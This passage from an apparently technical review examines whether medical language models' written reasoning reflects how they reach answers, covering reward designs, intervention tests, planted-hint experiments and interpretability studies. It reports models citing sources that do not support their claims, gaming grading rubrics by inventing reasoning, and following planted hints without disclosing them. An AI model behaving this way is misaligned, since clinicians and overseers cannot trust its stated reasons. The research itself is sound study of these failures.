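$$R_{\text{reason}}=\lambda_1R_{\text{node}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{struct}}+\lambda_3R_{\text{chain}}$$

The $\lambda$ values are weights. $R_{\text{node}}$ measures how closely the concepts in the model's text match those in the graph. $R_{\text{struct}}$ is the share of the graph's triplets that appear in the text, and $R_{\text{chain}}$ is the share that appear and form one connected piece.

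Suppose the apixaban graph has five triplets. Two connect the age and weight to their conditions, two connect the conditions to the total, and one connects the total to the dose. If the model leaves out the link from the weight condition to the total, it has four of the five, so $R_{\text{struct}}$ is 0.8. Only three of those four are still connected to each other, so $R_{\text{chain}}$ is 0.6. All three measures count how much of the graph appears in the text, so this part of the reward doesn't penalize extra false steps.

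The trained MedCEG model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 75.4% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, up from 61.6% before training. On MedCase, a set of open-ended questions from case reports, it scored 31.6%, compared with 19.1% for the best rival. But a version trained without reinforcement learning scored 28.1% on MedCase, so most of that lead came from imitating examples, not from the graph reward. MedCEG had also trained on cases from the same source as the MedCase questions.

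Mu and colleagues then had three language models grade the reasoning behind 2,000 correct answers from each system. MedCEG averaged 8.64 and the next-best system 7.89. Human experts graded 500 outputs, and 73.6% of the automated scores fell within half a point of theirs.

AlphaMed, a competing model trained with a reward for answers only, matched MedCEG's 75.4% on MedQA but scored just 0.98 for logical coherence. If a model can answer that well while writing such poor reasoning steps, the steps probably contribute little to its answers.

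### FaithMed

Zhang and colleagues reward steps that follow good clinical practice. They use the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. Working with clinicians, they wrote 26 yes-or-no checks, called rubrics. They tried these on 300 worked answers, merged rubrics that nearly always gave the same result, rewrote those that seldom applied and dropped those that almost every answer passed or almost every answer failed. This left 15 rubrics, and a medical expert made the final edits.

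One rubric requires a search query to keep any detail that could change the answer. In the apixaban case, "apixaban dose in atrial fibrillation, age over 80, low weight" would pass, and "apixaban uses" would fail. A second rubric requires each claim to match the passage it cites, including the direction of cause and effect. A third requires the model to compare the people described in a passage with the patient.

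The model works in turns, and in each turn it either searches or answers. A second language model marks every turn against the rubrics relevant to it, and the training software compares the marks with those of other attempts at a similar point. If $A$ measures how much better an attempt or turn did than its peers, the training signal is

$$A=A_{\text{answer}}+0.05\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

The larger of two Qwen3 models, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 61.2% accuracy across seven tests when each turn was marked separately, and 56.8% when the whole attempt received a single mark. A single mark can penalise a good early search for a bad final answer.

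The same model scored 52.5% with search but no extra training, and 56.5% after training that rewarded only its answers. More than half of FaithMed's further gain comes from MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On MMLU-Pro-Health, which Zhang and colleagues kept out of training, FaithMed did slightly worse than answer-only training (63.5% versus 66.1%).

The written steps also improved, but their scores started low. On a 100-point scale, the score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5, for applying it from 23.3 to 41.4, and for assessing the decision from 9.0 to 19.1. Training used the same rubrics, so these scores partly measure how well the model learned the marking scheme.

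Some rubrics can reward a model for describing reasoning it didn't do. For example, the rubric on premature conclusions is met only if the text names a tempting first idea, gives a reason against it and switches to a better one. A model that had the right answer from the start could meet this rubric by making up an initial mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that models may learn to satisfy the rubrics without eliminating unsupported claims.

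### MedAgent-R1

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search guidelines, drug labels, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, then write a cited summary of the evidence and an answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose by five points, but the share of unsupported claims almost doubled. The model was answering from memory and adding citations that did not support what it wrote. They call this failure "confident hallucination" and take it as their starting point.

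In one example, the answer-only model correctly recommended empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, but wrote incorrectly that the drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A clinician could easily miss the mix-up because the drug, the trial and the number are all real.

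MedAgent-R1 gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary passes an entailment check against its own citations:

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]+0.2\,r_{\text{valid}}+0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}+0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the gate, which equals 1 when $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For each claim, a separate model estimates the probability that the cited passage entails it. $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these probabilities if all of them are above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty that grows with the number of searches, up to eight.

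A correct answer with two relevant searches and three claims that score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 earns a total reward of 1 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.025 = 1.6. If the third claim were badly supported and scored 0.40, the gate would close and the reward would fall to 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.025 = −0.075, even though the answer was correct.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues took 800 questions, 200 from each of four exam sets. Three board-certified physicians read a shared pool of retrieved documents and wrote down the claims that a well-grounded summary should contain. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72. In one example, about a 55-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and reduced kidney function, the reference claims include the two-of-three rule for apixaban and the point that her kidney function alone does not justify the lower dose.

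The completeness score below, out of 100, measures overlap with the physicians' claims. The fabrication rate is the share of claims with no citation or with citations that don't support them, so it also includes true claims the model left uncited.

| Model | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then rewarded for answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
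| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% | 79.2 |

The fabrication rates are based on GPT-5.5's judgments. Two physicians checked 300 of the claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 91.3% of the time. The physicians' judgments gave fabrication rates of 29.9% for the answer-only model and 5.2% for the full model, so the large gap doesn't depend on the automated judge. The pattern also held for a 14-billion-parameter model, but Chen and colleagues did not train a much larger one.

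This is the strongest of the three results on citation support, achieved without reducing accuracy. Individual answers can still contain unsupported claims, and because the entailment check runs only during training, nothing flags those claims when a clinician uses the model.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

These three papers use "faithfulness" more narrowly than a clinician might expect. In MedCEG's evaluation, it means the reasoning sticks to the facts of the case. In MedAgent-R1, it means the cited passages support the claims, and FaithMed's rubrics similarly check how the text uses evidence. A judge can score all of this from the text alone, without finding out what determined the answer.

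Suppose two models write exactly the same chain for the 82-year-old, but one applies the label rule and the other wrongly gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80. Any reward based on the answer and the text must give them the same score. If the training questions include few patients over 80 who need the full dose, training will leave the shortcut in place and make its justification more convincing.

Chen and colleagues distinguish evidence grounding from "causal faithfulness", meaning whether the evidence influenced the decision, and acknowledge that their method can enforce only grounding. Grounding is still useful because it would have helped a clinician catch the 38% error, regardless of why the model recommended empagliflozin.

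Their best reply is an experiment in which they changed the evidence. They replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions, or removed them, and measured accuracy again:

| Training | Normal passages | Unrelated passages | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Answers only | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

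When given unrelated passages, the full model lost 16.6 points and the answer-only model lost 5.2. This is evidence that the training changed how the model reaches its answers, not just how it writes them up. If the full model had only learned to add better citations to its answers, it should have lost no more than the answer-only model.

The size of the effect is less certain. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test on the 800 questions, but the "normal" scores match their averages for the complete exam sets to two decimal places, so the drops may be differences between scores on different sets of questions. Comparing the models under altered evidence avoids this problem, and the full model is still about 11 points behind when the passages are unrelated.

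Part of the drop may also come from the model declining to choose an answer, which would count as wrong. Its instructions tell it to state when the evidence is insufficient, and a model trained to avoid unsupported claims may follow them more strictly. Declining would be sensible, and it would show that the model responds to missing evidence, but not that the evidence normally determines which answer it picks.

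The full model got 54.6% of the questions right even without any passages. Many of its correct answers with citations would probably have been the same without them.

The experiment also changed the retrieved passages rather than the written steps. It shows that retrieved text as a whole affects accuracy across hundreds of questions, but not whether a particular sentence, such as "58 kg meets the weight condition", affected a particular dose. That would take an intervention test on the sentence itself. The main experiments in MedCEG and FaithMed don't include one either; they vary the training and then score the answers and the text.

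## Testing whether a written chain reflects what the model used

An intervention test changes something the model receives or writes, runs the model again and compares the answers. The simplest version changes one fact about the patient.

### Changing a patient fact

In the apixaban case, raising the weight from 58 to 70 kg should restore the 5 mg dose. The faulty model that gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80 would still give 2.5 mg, so the weight link in its chain is false.

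Changing the weight in only one place may not be a fair test, because the chart may repeat it, and a model that finds "58 kg" in a nursing note may use that figure instead of the new one. A note that calls the patient underweight would also contradict the new weight. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the tester should run each version many times and compare how often each dose appears.

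Passing the test shows that weight affects the dose, but not that the model uses the label's threshold. A model that wrongly used 65 kg as the threshold would also switch to 5 mg at 70 kg. Testing 60 kg and 61 kg would reveal that mistake.

Asking a model what would change its answer is different from changing the input and checking the answer. A model can correctly write that the dose would be 5 mg at 61 kg, then recommend 2.5 mg when someone enters 61 kg. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests clinical answers with altered cases, treats the two separately and does not present its results as a measure of faithfulness.

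### When no single change alters the dose

Now suppose the same patient has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. All three conditions hold, one more than the label requires.

| Change | Conditions still met | Label dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Age, weight, creatinine | 2.5 mg |
| Age to 75 | Weight, creatinine | 2.5 mg |
| Weight to 70 kg | Age, creatinine | 2.5 mg |
| Creatinine to 1.1 | Age, weight | 2.5 mg |
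| Weight to 70 kg and creatinine to 1.1 | Age | 5 mg |
| Age to 75 and creatinine to 1.1 | Weight | 5 mg |
| Age to 75 and weight to 70 kg | Creatinine | 5 mg |

A program that applies the label reads and counts all three values, but changing any one of them would leave its answer the same, so a test that changes one fact at a time would make each value appear irrelevant. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model did not use the fact or that the other facts were enough without it. For the original patient, an unchanged dose was clear evidence against the chain only because the dose should have changed under the label.

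Changing two facts together distinguishes a model that follows the label from the faulty one. When the weight is set to 70 kg and the creatinine to 1.1, the model that follows the label changes the dose to 5 mg, while the faulty model stays at 2.5 mg because the patient is still over 80.

The number of tests rises quickly with the number of facts, though. A case with 20 facts needs 20 tests to change each fact alone, 190 to change each pair and more than a million to cover every combination. A tester can use the dosing rule to choose which pairs to change, but has no such guide for a diagnosis based on a dozen loosely related findings.

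### Removing a step

A tester can also edit the chain, because the steps a language model has written can influence its later answer. For example, the tester deletes the sentence "58 kg meets the weight condition", gives the model the rest of the chain and lets it finish. If the dose doesn't change, the model may not have needed the sentence, or it may have worked out the condition again from the weight in the chart.

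Four measures summarise such tests over many questions. For question $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the original answer, $T_i$ the number of steps and $\hat y_i^{(-t)}$ the answer after removing step $t$. Causal density is the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer:

$$\text{causal density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(-t)}\neq\hat y_i\big]$$

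If a chain has five steps and only one changes the answer when removed, its density is 0.2. The damage rate is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong, measured only on questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the average share of removals that make the answer right, measured only on questions it first got wrong. Net flip is the damage rate minus the rescue rate.

### Three commercial models on 100 exam questions

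*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from the MedQA exam set. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quote from the question, and then an answer. The researchers then replaced one quote at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and ran the model again.

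This procedure is closer to removing a patient fact than to removing a written step, because the model never sees its earlier chain.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Net flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 |

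When Afolabi and colleagues removed the text behind individual steps, the answer changed for only about a tenth of the steps. They take this as a sign that the models often justified their answers after the fact. They may be right, but exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could lose any one without changing its answer. In one of their examples, a baby has silver hair, abnormal white blood cells and "recurrent bacterial infections". Redacting those three words leaves the next sentence, which says that the baby has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

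In their review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) likewise object that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps.

The net flip results need more caution. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the negative values that removals helped more often than they harmed, but the two rates cover groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT-5, a damage rate of 0.05 over 92 questions amounts to about 4.6 questions lost, and a rescue rate of 0.31 over 8 questions amounts to about 2.5 gained. The same calculation gives 9.5 lost and 2.0 gained for Claude, and 8.0 lost and 2.4 gained for Gemini. Removals did more harm than good for all three models, which is why accuracy fell. (The text of the paper puts Claude's fall at one point, but the eight points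 in its results table fit the damage and rescue rates.)

Some of the rescues may also be due to chance. A model that is unsure between two options may pick the other one on a second run, and the paper doesn't describe a control in which the researchers repeated the unaltered question.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested for positional bias by showing each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asking a new question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that this kind of pattern cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned it. The newer models rarely followed the pattern, choosing B only 1% or 2% of the time when another option was correct.

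Gemini, however, scored 87% without the pattern, 80% when the right answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere. Afolabi and colleagues treat the effect of position as minimal, but the gap between the last two scores suggests that Gemini tended to avoid B, and none of its explanations mentioned this.

### Planting a hint

The third experiment added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the question. This tests whether the chain mentions an influence the tester knows is there.

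When the hint was wrong, Claude followed it in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Their accuracy dropped from 87–91% to 13–26%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51 of the 100 cases with a wrong hint, but in none of the 100 with a correct one. It followed wrong hints equally often whether or not it mentioned them.

The model has some reason to follow the hint, since the person asking has stated the answer as a fact. But the chain is misleading if it then argues for B from the symptoms alone, without mentioning the hint. The same could happen in a hospital if a referral letter says "suggest apixaban 5 mg" and the assistant copies that dose but justifies it with the patient's kidney function. The clinician would then think that two sources support the dose, when it came only from the letter.

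The software detected mentions by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler wording. Afolabi and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

In the last experiment, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 health questions from a Reddit forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, consistency, urgency and potential harm from 1 to 5, and the laypeople rated how trustworthy, clear and actionable the replies were. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, but the laypeople gave ChatGPT and Claude nearly equal scores for trustworthiness (3.98 and 3.91).

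Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Agreement within each panel was only moderate. Afolabi and colleagues call some of the physicians' ratings measures of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the text. From that, they could judge whether a reply was accurate and plausible but not how the model had produced it.

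### Larger audits in 2026

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, generating about 364,000 answers. Most of the models were open and had 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the test also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers edited the written chains by cutting them short, deleting a step, swapping a decisive word or changing the order, and had the models continue from the edited text. Accuracy barely changed. The models were also just as accurate when told to answer without writing any reasoning. These results are good evidence that the models did not need their written steps to answer multiple-choice questions. The tests also avoid the main weakness of redacting the question.

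Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by reversing a severity ("acute" to "chronic"), negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the chain did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same, a share they call the chain-decoupling rate. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, the model's chain still discussed the acute form.

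That example is a clear failure, but the 72.9% figure is harder to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model that noticed an edit, judged it irrelevant, kept its answer and left the edit out of the chain would still count as decoupled.

A bad model can also score well on this measure. Meditron-7B had the lowest decoupling rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and changed its answer after 44% of the edits that altered clinical evidence.

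*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, uses a stricter criterion. Its software edits one clinical detail in the chain and records the answer that a reader of the edited chain would give. The model passes only if it switches to that answer. In the apixaban case, the tester would change the step to "58 kg does not meet the weight condition" and check whether the model answers 5 mg. A model that answers at random will often change its answer but will rarely switch to the expected one every time.

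### Comparing stated and measured influence

Hints and edits test one influence at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole explanation with the measured effect of every fact in the question.

A second language model first lists the facts, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and writes versions of the question in which one fact is changed or missing. The model under test then answers every version 50 times, which shows how often it picks each option. The measured effect of fact $C$ is the average distance between the answers to the altered questions and the answers to the original:

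$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to question $x$, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values for the fact, and $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the new value. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The stated effect is the share of explanations, across the original and altered questions, that imply the fact mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between measured and stated effects over all the facts.

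Suppose an assistant that follows the label gives the correct apixaban dose in 90% of runs. For the original patient, changing the weight to 70 kg turns a 90–10 split in favour of 2.5 mg into a 90–10 split in favour of 5 mg, an effect of

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx1.76$$

Changing the age to 75 has the same effect, while raising the creatinine to 1.6 has no effect. Suppose the faulty model follows its own rule just as consistently, and both models' explanations cite age and weight every time and creatinine half the time.

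| Fact | Stated effect (both models) | Measured effect, label rule | Measured effect, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 1.0 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Faithfulness** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |

The explanations are identical, so only the measured effects reveal the difference. The individual rows are more useful than the final score because they show that weight is the false link.

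Matton and colleagues used this method on 30 MedQA questions about patients. They removed facts rather than changing them, because the meaning of a small change in a clinical value can be hard to judge. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain. All three models are several generations old.

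One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, with an effect of 0.32. Claude never mentioned it in its explanations, though it always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

This method also has the redundancy problem. For the patient with a creatinine of 1.6, changing any one of the three facts would have no effect on the answer of a model that follows the label perfectly, so there would be no variation to correlate with the explanation. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

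*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) proposes a simpler score for clinical decision support, which records only whether the answer changes when the cited text is deleted. This score is easier to compute and interpret, but it would miss a drop from 95% to 60% in the probability the model gives to one dose.

### Influences the chain leaves out

Suppose the assistant recommends a lower dose more often when the chart records the patient as Black, but its chain cites only age, weight and creatinine. Every statement in the chain is true and well supported, and a reader cannot tell from it that race affected the recommendation. A tester can detect the effect by changing only the recorded race, but must first think to test for it.

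Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of runs, and still preferred the woman in 70% after they swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. In another test, GPT-4o had to say which of two volunteers was incompetent. Their wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. The information about wealth mostly made the model decline to choose, probably because of its safety training, so an undisclosed influence is not always a prejudice.

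The medical evidence is weaker. On the 30 MedQA questions, demographic facts had little effect on the GPT models' answers, and the explanations seldom cited them. Xu and colleagues found that changing a patient's age or sex changed the accuracy of their open models by 9 to 30 percentage points, but age and sex often matter medically, so some of those changes may be justified. Neither result shows that race changed a medical answer without the written chain mentioning it, though 30 exam questions are far too few to rule that out.

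### Citations added after the answer

A citation, like a reasoning step, may have played no part in producing the answer. If a model produces a dose of 2.5 mg from memory and then finds a passage that supports it, the citation will still pass a check of whether the passage supports the answer.

Removing the passage is a weak test because the model may have learned the label in training, in which case it will give 2.5 mg with or without the passage. MedAgent-R1, for example, answered many exam questions correctly without any passages.

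Altering the passage is more informative. The tester could change the weight threshold in the retrieved label from 60 kg to 50 kg. The 58 kg patient would then meet only the age condition, so an assistant that relies on the passage should recommend 5 mg. If it recommends 2.5 mg and cites the altered passage as support, the passage did not determine the dose. If it recommends 2.5 mg and warns that the passage conflicts with the actual label, its clinical behaviour is good and its chain is accurate. The tester therefore has to read the explanation as well as the dose. The altered label must also be kept away from real patients.

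### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a written chain leaves out a hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning alone does not adequately explain a model's answer. They require the answer to depend on the written steps, and the chain to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They also expect the steps to meet normal standards of sound reasoning.

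Much of their evidence comes from hint tests. They cite 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged planted answers about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

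In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) responded to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that a chain that leaves out the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because it compresses a lot of parallel computation into a few sentences and can still describe part of the real reasoning.

They first argue that other tests give different results from the hint test. They replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. In those cases, the chain had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

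They also sampled many chains per question. If $c$ of $n$ samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten sampled chains mention the hint, one chain drawn from the ten has a 20% chance of mentioning it, and five chains have a 78% chance of including at least one that does. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this score rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for two others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples, extra samples made little difference for these models. This gives clinicians limited reassurance, because they normally read one chain and can't know what the other 15 would have mentioned.

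The strongest part of the reply is its mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big]\qquad\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

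Suppose the hint is a colleague's note in favour of 5 mg. Without the note, the model gives 5 mg with a probability of 0.05. Adding the note while keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.25. The tester then removes the note and replaces the original chain with the one the model wrote after reading the note. That chain stresses the risk of stroke, skips the weight condition and never mentions the colleague. If the probability is now 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.55, which means the note affected the dose mainly by changing the reasoning.

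Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a real indirect effect, acting through the chain, in all three of their small models on all three question sets. Hints in metadata acted mostly directly, while hints in formatting acted mostly through the chain. They later found indirect effects in several settings with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters. None of the questions were medical.

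This shows that a chain can fail a hint test and still have helped produce the answer. Such a chain is still inadequate evidence for a clinician, who in the example would read an argument about stroke risk without learning that a colleague's note had prompted it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that a model can need the written steps to solve hard problems. The stricter standard makes more sense for medical use, because a clinician might have rejected the cause that the chain left out.

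### The result depends on who counts the mentions

The test also requires deciding whether a chain mentions the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to classify the chains from 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a planted wrong answer. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the chains that the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the answer depended on the hint, the figure was 69.7%.

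The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. Many chains mentioned the opinion in passing, and Claude often classified the argument as not depending on it.

The cases from *Lie to Me* (2026) have no human labels that could settle which method is right. The study checked its classifiers only against each other. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with human labels. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated some of their analyses on chains that contained none of the hint's words, but this check did not cover the results from repeated sampling.

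Percentages from different hint studies are therefore not comparable, and Claude's 51% in the study by Afolabi and colleagues might be quite different with another classifier. The measured effect of changing a fact is more reliable, because software can compare two doses without interpreting any text.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal workings can also look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, trace how one pattern strengthens another, and intervene directly on the computation by suppressing a pattern to see whether the answer changes.

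Anthropic used this approach on its own models in 2025. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, but the internal trace showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value to reach it. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

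The same research tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on a diagnostic question. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found internal activity corresponding to it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a different symptom. This is direct evidence of an intermediate diagnosis that the model had not written down, and evidence of this kind could confirm a link in a chain.

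This evidence covers only one question, however, and Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Suppressing a pattern can have side effects, and models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so another route may take over when researchers block the first. The redundancy that hid the effect of the patient's weight can therefore also occur inside the model. Barez and colleagues add that the most detailed methods scale poorly to large models and that most of them work word by word, while a reasoning step spans a whole phrase or sentence.

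Medicine has hardly begun to use these methods. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced how a model's internal activity causes its answer or compared that activity with the written reasoning, although their search was not exhaustive. Access is also an obstacle. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can change the patient's weight from 58 to 70 kg and see whether the recommended dose changes, but it can't inspect the model's internal activity unless the developer allows it.

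## Chains for image models and risk scores

A chest X-ray model takes in a grid of brightness values, more than 100,000 of them in a 320-by-320-pixel image, and returns a probability for each finding. A risk score may combine dozens or hundreds of test results, diagnoses and vital signs into one percentage. Neither produces a record of the steps in between, so a developer who wants to link the output to the input has to analyse the finished model with a separate method or build the model differently.

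The apixaban patient's chart has no report on the heart valves, and the label does not recommend the drug for people with prosthetic valves. Suppose the hospital uses a model, which the FDA would regulate as a device, to detect prosthetic valves on chest X-rays. A mechanical valve shows up as a small metal ring. Surgeons who replace a valve through the breastbone usually close the bone with steel wires, which also show up. A model could learn to rely on the wires instead of the ring, and it would then raise a false alarm for someone who has wires from a bypass operation but still has their own valves. A useful chain would show whether the model relied on the ring or the wires.

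*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding heat maps and Shapley values to the safety files that the UK health service already keeps for its software. The proposal is conceptual, with one simulated sepsis example, so its value depends on how well these methods perform in tests.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a finding. In the simplest case, the network turns the X-ray into a coarse grid, perhaps 10 by 10, with about a thousand numbers describing each square. If $A_k(u,v)$ is number $k$ at square $(u,v)$ and $w_k$ is the weight the model gives that number for the finding, the square's contribution is

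$$M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

The contributions add up to the model's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Grad-CAM, the most common method, displays the positive ones. For this type of network, the map is therefore an exact breakdown of the last step of the calculation, but it shows only the location of the evidence, not what it consists of. The steel wires run down the middle of the chest, partly in front of the heart, so if a model relied on them, the map could highlight an area close to where a valve would be.

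With other networks and methods, a heat map isn't guaranteed to reflect what the model learned, so researchers began testing the maps by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. If a map looks the same afterwards, it must reflect the outlines in the image and not the model's training. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods failed this test.

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test in the most recent large study. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models of different types on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. When they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03 for one model and −0.13 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings.

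The maps were much worse than radiologists at locating findings. On 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, the map's hottest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the better model and 38.1% for the other. When a separate group of radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Even a good overlap can be partly luck, because many findings always appear in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hot area of each map, then moved a box of the same size elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, one of these displaced boxes always counted as a hit under the loosest criterion. The two standard heat-map methods reliably beat the displaced boxes on only two to four of the seven other findings. The displaced boxes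 can be beaten, since radiologists did so on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested in another collection.

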